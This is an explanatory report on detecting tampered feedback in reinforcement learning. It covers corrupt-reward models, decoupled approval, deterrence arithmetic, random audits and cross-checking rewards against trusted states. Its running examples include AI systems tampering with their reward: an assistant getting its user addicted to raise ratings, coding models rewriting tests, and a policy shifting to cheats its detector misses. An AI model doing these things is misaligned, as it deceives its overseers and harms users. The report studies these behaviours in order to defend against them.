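# Detecting tampered feedback during training, its costs and its loopholes

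## Tampering with feedback and what it means to detect it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Atari games and Go, and it is now also used to train the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The method depends on the score measuring what the designers think it measures. A program that can interfere with how the score is produced may learn to change the score instead of doing the task, which AI safety researchers call tampering. One natural defence is to look for tampering during training and discard, correct or penalise anything suspect. Researchers have proposed versions of this since at least 2017, but they keep running into the same two problems. Good checks are expensive, and training tends to produce forms of tampering that cheaper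 checks miss.

### Scores, policies and updates

The *agent* is the program being trained, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a kitchen or a folder of computer code. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, which is a complete description of the environment at that moment, and the agent takes an *action*. The state then changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for a little less.

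Mathematicians write this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The policy improves by small adjustments. In policy gradient methods, a widely used family of algorithms, the policy is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. After an action a in a state s, the algorithm works out which change in θ would make that action more probable there, and moves θ that way in proportion to the reward r:

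θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises this probability, and α sets the step size. A large reward makes the action much more likely, a small one barely changes its probability, and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward enters the formula only as a number, so the update is the same whatever made the reward high.

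The source of r depends on the task. A video game has a score counter, but nobody has a formula for how well a house was tidied or a question answered, so designers have to build a judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three arrangements for language models. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer. In the second, an AI judge replaces the people. In the third, an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a piece of code, passes or fails the output. *Feedback* is the general word for any such signal, whether a reward, a rating or a comparison.

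### True and observed feedback

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the learning algorithm receives the same score that the scoring process sent. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. The paper is named after a simulated 3D world that its authors built at the AI laboratory DeepMind to study what happens when the assumption doesn't hold. The assumption is reasonable for a simulated game, because the reward channel is outside the game. It is less reasonable when the score comes from a person who spends the day with the agent.

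The running example is an automated personal assistant. The designer wants it to be useful, so the system regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and training favours whatever raises the ratings. The system can raise them by helping the user, but also by making the user easier to please. For instance, it could get the user addicted to games, which would make their preferences more predictable and therefore easier to satisfy.

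Suppose that, before the assistant arrived, the user would have rated a day of good help 7 out of 10 and a day of addictive games 3. Once hooked, the user rates the games 9. The *true feedback* on the day of games is 3, which is what the scoring process would have returned if nothing had interfered with it. The *observed feedback*, which the learning algorithm receives, is 9. The difference of 6 is *corruption*. Because the update rule uses the observed feedback, the games beat the good help, and training pushes the policy towards them. The assistant doesn't plan any of this. Some early exploration happens to lead the user towards games, the ratings rise, and training reinforces the behaviour that raised them.

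When a training process rewards tampering more than honest behaviour in this way, there is an *incentive to tamper*. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, analyse a simple case in which tampering adds a fixed amount to the score. An ordinary algorithm that maximises the score of each step then learns to choose the action with the highest sum of true approval and expected corruption. If the corruption is large compared with the differences in approval, it determines which action is chosen, and the resulting policy can be very bad by the designer's standards. They also distinguish incentive from capability. A weak system may have a strong incentive to tamper but never find a way to do it, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger system would behave after the same training.

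### Tampering and reward gaming

A score can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat racing game, and the agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The game computed the score as programmed, but the score measured the wrong thing. This is *reward gaming*, which means scoring well on a badly specified reward without interfering with the process that computes it.

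Kumar and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering by which of two assumptions about feedback fails. Gaming requires feedback to be inaccurate, meaning that what the designer's process sends out doesn't reflect what the designer wants. Tampering requires it to be insecure, meaning that it is altered before it arrives. In their example, an AI manages an economy and earns reward for a basket of indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. Even a long list leaves something out, and a policy that sacrifices whatever is missing is gaming the reward. The AI is tampering if it instead influences how statisticians conduct their surveys, so that reported unemployment falls while the number of people out of work stays the same.

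Gaming and tampering also call for different remedies. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue that a better reward model would in principle cure gaming, but that tampering bypasses or changes the reward model, however good it is, and may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback that trains the model. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. For the personal assistant, changing what the user likes would roughly correspond to tampering with the reward function, and hiding a botched errand from the user to tampering with its inputs.

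Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell an agent that "actively" tampers from one that merely fails to keep the scoring process in working order. Random exploration and the ordinary physics of the environment can also corrupt a score. In a simulation, they can measure the gap between the value written and the value read. A detector in a real training run usually can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the true value.

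The literature uses terms loosely, which matters when comparing results. *Reward hacking* is the wider term and covers both gaming and tampering. Leike and colleagues used it that way in 2018, and Wang and colleagues still do. The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts reward hacks into four levels, from padding an answer with words that judges like, through fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the judge, up to what they call environment-level exploitation, which includes reward tampering and the rewriting of tests by coding agents. A detector of reward hacks may therefore cover much more than tampering, or may not cover tampering at all.

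### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem into a mathematical form that later work has built on. A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is an ordinary decision process with states S, actions A, transitions T and a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s, plus one extra ingredient, a corruption function C. It takes a state and the true reward there, and returns the reward that the agent observes:

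observed reward in s = C(s, R(s))

The agent sees only the output. Its success depends on R, which it never sees directly.

One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that the sensor reads the maximum. In the model, the observed reward C(shower, r) is 1 whatever the true reward r, while C(s, r) = r in every state s where the sensor works. An algorithm that maximises observed reward sends the robot to the shower and keeps it there. A high reading alone doesn't show that the sensor is broken, because the robot's record of rewards is also consistent with the shower reward being real and the reward for baking cakes being corrupt. A detector therefore needs something besides the reward numbers, such as a state that the designers have secured, a person looking on, or a well-founded belief about how true rewards vary.

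Two features of the model affect how far its results carry over. First, corruption belongs to states, so "tampering" here means going to a state where C inflates the reward, and a *loophole* in a detector is such a state that the agent can reach and the detector usually fails to flag. Second, the model does not distinguish between causes of corruption. Everitt and colleagues defined true reward by the designers' intentions, so they count the boat circling in its lagoon as corruption, along with the agent that hijacks its own reward channel. To isolate tampering, Kumar and colleagues assumed that feedback is accurate and relaxed only the assumption that it is secure. They also extended the model to a "corrupt feedback MDP", in which the agent can query its supervisor and receive ratings or demonstrations, any of which may be corrupted.

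### What to do with a detection

A *detector* is any procedure, human or automatic, that labels feedback or behaviour as tampered. The label has no effect until the training process acts on it, which it can do in three ways.

The simplest response to detected tampering is to discard the feedback. The algorithm drops the flagged episode before updating the policy, so the episode contributes zero to the formula above. The user's 9 for the day of games no longer pushes the policy towards games, but it doesn't push the policy away from them either. A false alarm loses only some data.

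A more ambitious response is to replace the corrupt number with a better estimate of the true one. If the training process can put the 3 back where the 9 was, training favors good help, as it would have without the interference. But the designer must now know what the feedback should have been, as well as that something is wrong with it. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proposed recovering the true reward of a state by observing it from other states, either from one known to be safe or from enough of them to take a majority vote. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the reward of a flagged state with a cautious estimate based on the rewards of other states and their distance from it. In the approach of Leike and colleagues, a person spots attempts to hack the reward model during training and supplies new feedback to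 fix it.

Finally, the designer can punish the behaviour by attaching a negative reward to whatever the detector flags. The designer needs to know less than for replacement, only that tampering took place, and the agent loses reward when it is caught. False alarms do more harm than they do with replacement, though, because the penalty trains the agent out of honest behaviour. Leike and colleagues, discussing how to prevent unacceptable outcomes, also warn that an agent can make up for a large negative reward with an even larger positive one later, and that reward hacking is a ready source of large rewards. They suggest that blocking an action outright can work better than penalising it.

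Uesato and colleagues also mention running the detector on the finished system, outside the training loop, and not deploying the system if it tampers. This use doesn't change the incentives in training.

### The judgement of 2020

Uesato and colleagues proposed a method called decoupled approval. The agent takes one action and asks its supervisor about another, drawn independently from the same policy, and the algorithm learns only from the supervisor's answer. If the action taken inflates that answer by a fixed amount, it does so whichever action the agent asks about, so the tampering action gains no advantage from its own tampering. The researchers call the approach tampering-agnostic because the supervisor does not need to recognise tampering. The drawback is that nothing in the method teaches the agent to avoid tampering.

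They compared this method with approaches that detect tampered feedback to avoid training on it, citing Everitt et al. (2017), Leike et al. (2018) and Mancuso et al. (2019). They argued that these approaches either depend on resource-intensive checks or leave the incentive to tamper in place if the detector has even one loophole. However, these approaches can actively discourage tampering, which a tampering-agnostic method cannot, so they can complement other solutions.

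Kumar and colleagues give an example of a *costly check*. An AI runs a trading firm that holds assets with no clear market price, and it learns to doctor the function that computes the firm's profit. The owners could reliably catch this by selling everything for cash and counting the money, but no firm could afford to do that often. A cheaper detector can check every episode, but it may have loopholes. Uesato and colleagues granted that a detector that misses nothing should be enough to prevent tampering. If the detector misses some form of tampering, that form still earns its inflated score, and they expected training to find it, as it did in their own experiment with a learned detector.

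Three of the judgement's six authors, Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, had co-written the 2017 paper, and Everitt and Legg had also co-written the 2018 one, so it is not a rival's dismissal. But it takes up only a few sentences in a survey of related work, and Uesato and colleagues did not say which fault belongs to which paper. The three proposals rely on different things: one uses trusted states and majority votes, another a watchful user, and Mancuso and colleagues' the assumption that true rewards change gradually from state to state while corrupt ones jump. It isn't obvious that an assumption about smoothness is a costly check, or that a majority vote has loopholes in the sense that a neural network does. Nor does a method obviously discourage tampering if it merely avoids training on tainted data, which is how Uesato and colleagues describe the group. Judging whether the criticism and the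 credit are fair requires examining each of the three papers.

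## When a detector removes the incentive to tamper

Most detectors miss some tampering. Whether such a detector still removes the incentive to tamper depends on how much reward the agent gains if tampering succeeds and how much it loses if tampering fails. Uesato and colleagues give no numbers for this, so the simple calculation below uses figures invented for this report. It treats each episode as a single choice between tampering and honest work.

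### The deterrence condition

Set the average return of honest behaviour to 0 and measure everything else from there. Let G be the gain from tampering that nobody notices. If the detector catches the tampering, the training process cancels the gain and imposes a penalty, so the episode returns −P. *Recall*, or d, is the share of tampering that the detector catches. On average, an episode of tampering returns

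(1 − d) · G − d · P

Tampering pays whenever (1 − d)G exceeds dP. Deterrence therefore requires

P > G · (1 − d) / d

or, equivalently, recall above G / (G + P). With G = 100, a detector that catches half of all tampering needs a penalty above 100. One that catches 90% needs only about 11, and one that catches 10% needs 900.

An imperfect detector can still deter tampering if its misses are random. If it misses one case in ten whatever the agent does, the agent can't choose which cases go undetected, so tampering isn't worth the risk. The 2020 judgement is too harsh on such a detector, but it fits much better when the agent can influence which cases the detector misses.

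G is the gap between the scores from tampering and from honest work, so it grows on hard tasks, where honest work scores low. It can also be very large. In REALab, the score was the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. Uesato and colleagues mention that ordinary reinforcement learning agents got returns roughly 300 times as large as in a setup that kept the reward out of the agent's reach. If tampering returns 300 times what honest work does, even a detector with 90% recall needs a penalty of about 33 times the honest return to remove the incentive.

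### Average recall and the weakest point

An agent can usually tamper in more than one way. Suppose that G and P are both 100, and that the detector catches method A 99% of the time and method B 20% of the time. Then

A returns 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 100 = −98

B returns 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 = +60

The designer tests the detector on known cases, 95% of which are A. Measured recall is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95%. Putting 95% into the formula gives tampering an average return of −90, which looks safe but assumes that the agent tampers in the same proportions as the test set. B still yields 60 more than honest work, so training favours it. As the agent shifts to B, recall on its actual tampering falls towards 20%, although the detector hasn't changed.

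Whether a detector removes the incentive to tamper depends on its recall for the method with the best expected return, which is not necessarily the method it catches least often. If a method gains 1,000 when it goes undetected and loses 100 when caught, and the detector catches it 80% of the time, its expected return is 0.20 × 1,000 − 0.80 × 100 = +120, twice as much as B.

*HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat while writing code (reward hacking in the broad sense), reports a similar shift. In one experiment, training subtracted a penalty proportional to the probability, as estimated by a simple text classifier, that the finished files contained a cheat. Cheats made up 5.6% of the solutions that passed their tests between training steps 21 and 120, and 46% between steps 121 and 240. By then, given one cheating and one honest solution, the classifier ranked the cheating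 one as more suspicious only 13–18% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The uncertainty is large (one interval runs from 8% to 78%) because a few training runs produced most of the remaining cheats. Still, the classifier's accuracy on cases collected beforehand was a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained model's solutions.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by arranging the task so that every method of tampering leaves the same trace. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), another coding testbed, a model can earn an undeserved pass only by editing a file, and an automatic comparison of the files before and after catches any edit, so the model has no undetected method to switch to. Few real tasks limit tampering in this way.

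### The price of a larger penalty

A designer who knows about B but can't improve the detector could raise the penalty instead. Deterring B requires P above 100 × 0.80 / 0.20 = 400. The penalty also applies to *false positives*, the honest episodes that the detector labels as tampering. At a false positive rate of 1%, a penalty of 400 lowers the average reward for honest episodes by 4.

Honest work is now slightly less attractive, so the penalty has to rise a little more to compensate. With a false positive rate f, the condition becomes

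P > G · (1 − d) / (d − f)

which for B means about 421. The denominator matters more than this small correction suggests. As recall falls towards the false positive rate, the required penalty grows without limit, and below that point no penalty works, because each increase hurts honest behaviour more than tampering.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) contains a similar result for language models that learn from an unreliable checker. In its mathematical model, the direction of learning depends only on the share of correct answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. Wrong answers die out if this difference is positive and take over if it is negative. A penalty for tampering is harder to get right because d must exceed f and P must also be large enough relative to G.

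An average penalty of 4 per episode can also fall unevenly on honest behaviors. Suppose that the personal assistant sometimes suggests a chess game to a user who has asked for one, and that the detector mistakes 10% of these suggestions for an attempt to get the user hooked. Each suggestion then carries an average penalty of 40. Unless offering the game earns more reward than that, the assistant learns to stop, and the user loses an honest service.

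### What punishing, discarding and missing do to the policy

The policy gradient update, θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s), uses sampled episodes because trying every possible sequence of actions is infeasible. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) credits the approach to Williams (1992), whose algorithm is called REINFORCE.

Take the simplest possible policy, with a single adjustable number θ that sets the probability p of tampering. In the usual logistic form, ∇ log π is 1 − p for an episode of tampering. Then a tampering episode can have three effects:

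- If the detector misses it, r = G and θ rises by α · G · (1 − p).
- If training punishes it, r = −P and θ falls by α · P · (1 − p).
- If training discards it, θ stays where it is.

Honest episodes return 0 and leave θ alone. With punishment, the average change per episode is

α · p · (1 − p) · [(1 − d)G − dP]

The term in brackets is the expected return from before, so the deterrence condition also tells us whether training makes tampering more or less likely. The factor p(1 − p) affects how quickly this happens. When tampering is very rare, even a strong incentive changes the policy slowly, and a method that the agent never tries gets no reinforcement.

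Discarding amounts to setting P to 0, so the bracket becomes (1 − d)G, which is positive for any recall below 100%. For method A, discarding shrinks the average push towards tampering from 100 to 1, while punishing turns it into −98. Discarding can therefore delay tampering for a long time, but it never makes tampering unattractive. Uesato and colleagues wrote that detection can actively discourage tampering, but on this arithmetic it does so only when detected tampering is punished.

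The one exception is an algorithm that uses raw scores, because it also reinforces honest episodes. Suppose that honest work scores 10, tampering scores 110, and training discards 99% of the tampering. A tampering episode then contributes 1.1 on average and an honest one contributes 10, so training favours honest behaviour. But practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, to reduce noise. If the baseline is the average of the episodes that survive the filter, honest episodes score slightly below it and undetected tampering scores well above it, so honest work loses its advantage.

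When training punishes one of several behaviours, it also matters which of the others gain probability. Suppose that an agent is honest 94% of the time, uses A 5% of the time and B 1% of the time, with a separate adjustable number for each. If their average returns are 0, −98 and +60 respectively, the expected update (in units of α) is about +4.0 for honest behaviour, −4.7 for A and +0.6 for B. B therefore becomes less likely relative to honest behaviour at first, even though it has a higher average return, because most of the probability that leaves A goes to whatever is already common. Once A has almost gone, this effect fades and each further update favours B on average. Anyone watching the detector's alarms would see a steep fall in tampering well before B began to rise quickly.

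The effect of a penalty also depends on what the model already tends to do. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that, in language models, penalising a less likely candidate for the next word can shift probability towards the most likely one, while penalising the most likely candidate can spread probability more evenly. By the same logic, punishing A strengthens honest behaviour if that is already the norm, but strengthens B if B is the norm.

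### Costly checks as random audits

So far we have assumed that the detector can run on every episode. If a check takes too many resources for that, the training process can use it as an audit, choosing episodes at random and punishing any tampering it finds. If the check never makes a mistake, the audit rate takes the place of recall and is the same for every method of tampering, so the agent can't find a weak method B. The audit deters tampering when its rate exceeds G / (G + P). For G = 100, this threshold is 50% with a penalty of 100 and 10% with a penalty of 900.

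The trading firm described by Kumar and colleagues illustrates the savings from auditing less often. Its owners can verify its books only by selling its assets, and the books might record $1 million in assets that would fetch only $10. Suppose, to add our own figures, that a forced sale of everything costs 5% of the firm's value and that the owners decide each quarter whether to hold one. The sales would cost about 10% of the firm's value a year at an audit rate of 50%, but only about 2% at a rate of 10%. A larger penalty makes the lower rate possible, and nobody has to impose it as long as the AI never tampers.

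Becker (1968) studied this trade-off in *Crime and Punishment*. He treated crime as an ordinary economic choice, where a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. In his model, convicted offenders keep the proceeds, so his punishment corresponds to G + P here. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves crime unchanged and saves money on police and courts. The cheapest policy is then to make convictions extremely rare and punishments extremely severe. Becker thought that real offenders were different, because evidence on serious crimes in the United States suggested that they responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this means that they like risk.

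A standard reinforcement learning algorithm is closer to Becker's simple case than people are, because its objective is the average return. But it has to estimate that average from a limited sample. The table shows the minimum penalty for three audit rates when G = 100, how widely the returns from tampering vary at that penalty, and how often none of the tampering episodes in a batch with 20 of them would be audited.

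| Audit rate | Penalty must exceed | Standard deviation of returns | Chance that all 20 escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | about 1 in a million |
| 10% | 900 | 300 | 12% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 995 | 82% |

The incentive is the same in every row, but in the bottom row four batches out of five would push the policy towards tampering, and an occasional huge penalty would have to reverse that. Training might eventually teach the policy not to tamper, but it would be noisy, and a designer who stopped at the wrong moment could end up with a policy that tampers.

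Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied audits that are perfect but expensive. In one version of his model, a firm's insider knows how much a project earned, but an outside investor can find out only through an audit. The insider either pays a fixed sum or reports that the project did badly and submits to the audit. Townsend showed that auditing a random share of the bad reports can be better than auditing all of them, because it saves money and the threat of an audit still keeps the insider honest. Audits must be frequent enough that the insider doesn't gain by reporting a bad result after a good one. The chance of an audit can approach zero only if the insider's loss from being caught has no limit.

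Unlike Townsend's insider, who gains by reporting too little, an agent that tampers gains by inflating its score, so a designer could concentrate audits on high scores. If a score is s above what honest work normally earns, the audit rate needs to exceed s / (s + P), where P is the penalty. With a penalty of 100, that is about 9% for a gain of 10, 50% for 100 and 90% for 900. The designer would often audit honest episodes with unusually good results, but a perfect audit would clear them.

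All this works only if the agent cannot predict the audit. If the trading firm always sells its assets in the last week of the year, the AI can falsify the accounts in January and correct them in December, because the audit rate in January is zero, whatever the yearly average. For some kinds of tampering, there is also no perfect check, even for occasional use. Kumar and colleagues considered adding a tampering meter to REALab that the designer could consult a limited number of times, but pointed out that this would assume human supervisors can always recognise tampering if they try hard enough. Cash in the bank is fairly convincing evidence about a trading firm, but it is harder to think of equivalent evidence for the assistant's user, whose own preferences have changed.

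### Limits on the penalty

The formulas let the designer choose any P, but many training systems restrict it. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in the corrupt reward MDP, and that honest work earns h. If undetected tampering earns the maximum of 1 and detected tampering earns the minimum of 0, deterrence requires recall above 1 − h. The detector must catch more than 10% of tampering when honest work earns 0.9, and more than 90% when it earns 0.1. Detection is therefore least effective as a deterrent on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to gain from tampering.

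Rescaling can have a similar effect. Many methods for training language models sample a group of answers to the same question, subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose seven honest answers in a group of eight score 0 and the eighth tampers. The eighth answer's rescaled score is about +2.65 if the detector misses the tampering and about −2.65 if the detector catches it, whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. In this simple case deterrence requires recall above 50%, and no penalty would deter method B.

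The penalty also has to reach the learning algorithm intact, but it usually arrives as part of the same score that the agent is tampering with. If tampering adds 1,000 to the score, a penalty of 400 arrives as a reward of 600. Uesato and colleagues tried to prevent this in their detector experiment by ending the episode when the detector fired. The problem is worse when the penalty depends on a person's judgement. A user who is hooked on games is unlikely to punish the assistant for suggesting them.

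Since both d and P have limits, it makes sense to reduce G too. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining a detector with a training method, such as decoupled approval, in which undetected tampering brings no advantage. If such a method reduced G to 0, B would return −20 instead of +60 at the original penalty of 100, even though the detector would still miss it four times out of five.

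## Cross-checking rewards against trusted states and majority votes

The penalty calculations took the detector's recall as given, but they apply only if the detector can tell a corrupt reward from a genuine one. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved that this can't be done from the rewards alone. They found that the agent can tell them apart if it also has either a state that the designers can trust or enough separate views of the same state to take a vote. Their analysis uses the corrupt reward MDP, in which a corruption function C turns true rewards into observed ones.

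### A world and its mirror image

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy for the world it is in. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so they consider the worst case among all the worlds it might face. They prove in Theorem 11, their No Free Lunch theorem, that if the designers know nothing about C, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

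The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Given a true reward function R and a corruption function C, define

R′(s) = 1 − R(s) and C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The mirror world swaps good and bad states by changing each true reward from R(s) to 1 − R(s), but its corruption function cancels the change. The observed reward is C′(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, R(s)), the same as in the original world, so the agent has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both.

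Suppose the house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower observes a reward of 1 there and 0.6 for baking cakes in the kitchen. In one possible world, the shower is worth 0 and the cakes are worth 0.6. In another, the shower is worth 1, the cakes are worth 0.4, and the kitchen reading is the corrupt one. If the robot spends k of its 100 time steps in the kitchen, its regret is 60 − 0.6k in the first world and 0.6k in the second. The two regrets always add up to 60, so the robot's worst-case regret is lowest, at 30, when it splits its time evenly.

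In the general case, each step likewise earns R in one world and 1 − R in the other, so a policy's true rewards in the two worlds sum to the number of steps. Its two regrets therefore sum to the gap between the best and worst possible totals in the original world, and at least one regret must be half that gap or more.

With many states, the agent can do even worse. Suppose the sensor gives the same reading everywhere and the agent can move freely between n states. At least one state gets no more than 1/n of the agent's time, and that state might be the only one with any true reward. Every strategy therefore has a worst-case average regret of at least 1 − 1/n per step, and wandering at random has exactly that. Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that, without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

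Detection is still possible, but every detector depends on an assumption about how observed rewards relate to true ones. Uesato and colleagues cite Theorem 11 as their reason for analysing only tampering that adds the same amount to every answer. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) contains a similar result for agents that infer a reward function from feedback. Once the designer has chosen a model of how the feedback relates to the true reward, the worst-case error has a lower bound that even unlimited data can't reduce. If that bound is too high under every realistic model, the designer should conclude that the data are inadequate for the task.

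### An agent that allows for corruption

Everitt and colleagues examined, under assumptions that favor the agent, whether a cleverer agent could reason its way around corrupt rewards. The designers have secured some safe states, and at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any of them. High rewards are also common, with at least half of the risky states worth 1/2 or more.

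One agent in the comparison maximises observed reward, and the other maximises expected true reward. The second agent assigns a probability to every world it might be in and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. If the updated probabilities indicated that the shower reading was false, the agent would leave the shower.

Theorem 16 shows that both agents can still suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. Suppose there are six risky states, with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The reasoning agent visits them all and settles in the one it considers best, say the state with an observed reward of 1. But its observations are also consistent with a world in which two states are corrupt. In that world, the true reward of the agent's chosen state is 1/6, while the state with an observed reward of 1/6 has a true reward of 1. The agent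 gets 1/6 per step forever when it could have got 1, so its average regret is 5/6. With 100 risky states, it would be 0.99.

A similar construction works for whichever state the agent prefers. More experience doesn't help, because both worlds keep producing the same readings. The main exception is an agent whose beliefs are so evenly balanced that it has no preference.

This is a worst case, and an agent whose favourite state happened to be uncorrupted would do well. But corruption isn't usually independent of what agents prefer. In the shower and boat racing examples, the agent heads for the corrupt state because it is corrupt. In the bad world with six states, an agent that wandered at random would earn 0.58 per step, over three times as much as the one that reasoned carefully. *Quantilisation*, the paper's alternative without detection, uses this advantage of randomness by having the agent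 settle in a random state among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Under the same generous conditions, its average regret is at most about 0.06 if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt.

### Observing one state from another

Everitt and colleagues attribute the failure to states being "self-observing", meaning that in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Its only evidence about the shower's reward comes from the sensor that fails there, so no other reading can contradict that sensor.

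*Decoupled reinforcement learning* removes this restriction. In each state s, the agent receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if s′ isn't observable from s. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how useful it is to have a robot standing in the shower. Corruption now depends on the state the agent is in when it receives a report. Every reward reported in a sound state is correct, but any reward reported in a corrupt state may be false.

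The paper illustrates the difference with two states. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. The agent receives a report of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each report comes from the state it describes. In the decoupled version, the agent receives both reports from each state. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

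| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Ordinary: corrupt states | Decoupled: corrupt states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 0 and 0 | state 2 | both |
| 1 and 1 | state 1 | both |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the ordinary agent can rule out only the last row. The decoupled agent can rule out every row except the first, so it knows the true rewards.

### When the agent can learn the true reward

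Theorem 19 extends this to any finite number of states. The agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe it from a trusted state
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt.

A report from a trusted state is correct by assumption. If at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote among 2q + 1 observing states gives the correct reward, because at least q + 1 of the reports are correct and all the correct reports agree. The vote needs three observers if one state may be corrupt and 21 if ten may be.

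Under the same conditions, the reasoning agent's average regret falls to zero over time (Theorem 20). The proof relies on a comparison with a simple strategy, which explores until the true rewards are known and then runs a standard learning algorithm. This strategy's average regret falls to zero, and an agent that maximises expected true reward can't do worse in expectation under its own beliefs. The agent that failed in Theorem 16 therefore reasoned adequately but needed better data.

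Correcting the rewards can also discourage tampering. Once a trusted report corrects the assistant's 9 for the day of addictive games to 3, that day scores 4 less than a day of good help, much as if the designer had imposed a small penalty. Uesato and colleagues rightly credited the 2017 paper with this ability, but it depends on the evaluator understanding what the games do to the user. An evaluator who hears only that the user had fun might also give the games a 9.

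Neither theorem requires the agent to label anything as corrupt, but Everitt and colleagues remark that, under slightly weaker conditions, an agent could identify corrupt states and exclude them. For example, when q is 2, votes need five observers. If a state's report contradicts a trusted state, the reporting state must be corrupt. Once the agent excludes it, at most one corrupt state remains and three observers are enough. The remark is one sentence long and has no proof, but it is the closest the paper comes to the kind of detection that Uesato and colleagues criticised.

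### What the checks cost

Checking rewards against trusted states takes people's time. In one form of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a supervisor occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. The evaluation can be trusted if the agent receives it somewhere safe, such as the lab where its designers built it. If the designers rely on trusted states alone, they need at least one such evaluation for every state. That is easy for a robot with ten states, but even a 20 by 20 image of black and white pixels has 2^400 possible states.

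In a task of realistic size, the designers would have to train a model to generalise from the evaluated states to all the others. Theorem 19 doesn't cover the model's mistakes, and Everitt and colleagues list infinite state spaces among their open questions. Uesato and colleagues argue that asking about random states may be inefficient. Decoupled approval uses queries only about states that the agent encounters.

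Majority voting doesn't require trusted states, but the agent has to visit the states that supply the votes, including any corrupt ones. This does little harm if the corruption is a faulty sensor in the shower. But to visit a state where the user is hooked on games, the assistant has to get the user hooked. The theorem assumes that the agent can always return from any state, but the assistant may not be able to reverse the user's addiction.

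Everitt and colleagues also give an upper bound on how long learning takes. The expected number of steps is at most

4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states and D is the *diameter*, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, using the best route. With a diameter of 2, four actions and ten states, the bound is 2,048,000 steps.

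The figure is so large because the agent in the proof explores by acting at random. If it followed the best route, it would reach a given state within 2D = 4 steps at least half the time. Four random actions match those of the best route with probability 1/4⁴ = 1/256, so each attempt has at least a 1 in 512 chance of success. At four steps per attempt, reaching the state takes at most 2,048 steps on average. The agent then receives a report on one of the ten states at random, so waiting for a particular report multiplies the time by 10. Finally, the proof adds up the waiting times for all 100 pairs of observing and observed states, as if the agent learned nothing about the other pairs while waiting for one.

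This is a loose upper bound, and the true number of steps could be thousands of times smaller. If the random agent visits all ten states about equally often, each step reveals one of the 100 pairs roughly at random, so the agent would see all of them in around 520 steps. But random exploration can be slow when mistakes erase progress. In a corridor where the agent must choose correctly among four actions ten times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start, a random agent would need over a million steps to reach the end. An agent that remembered the route would need far fewer.

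### How a majority can be wrong

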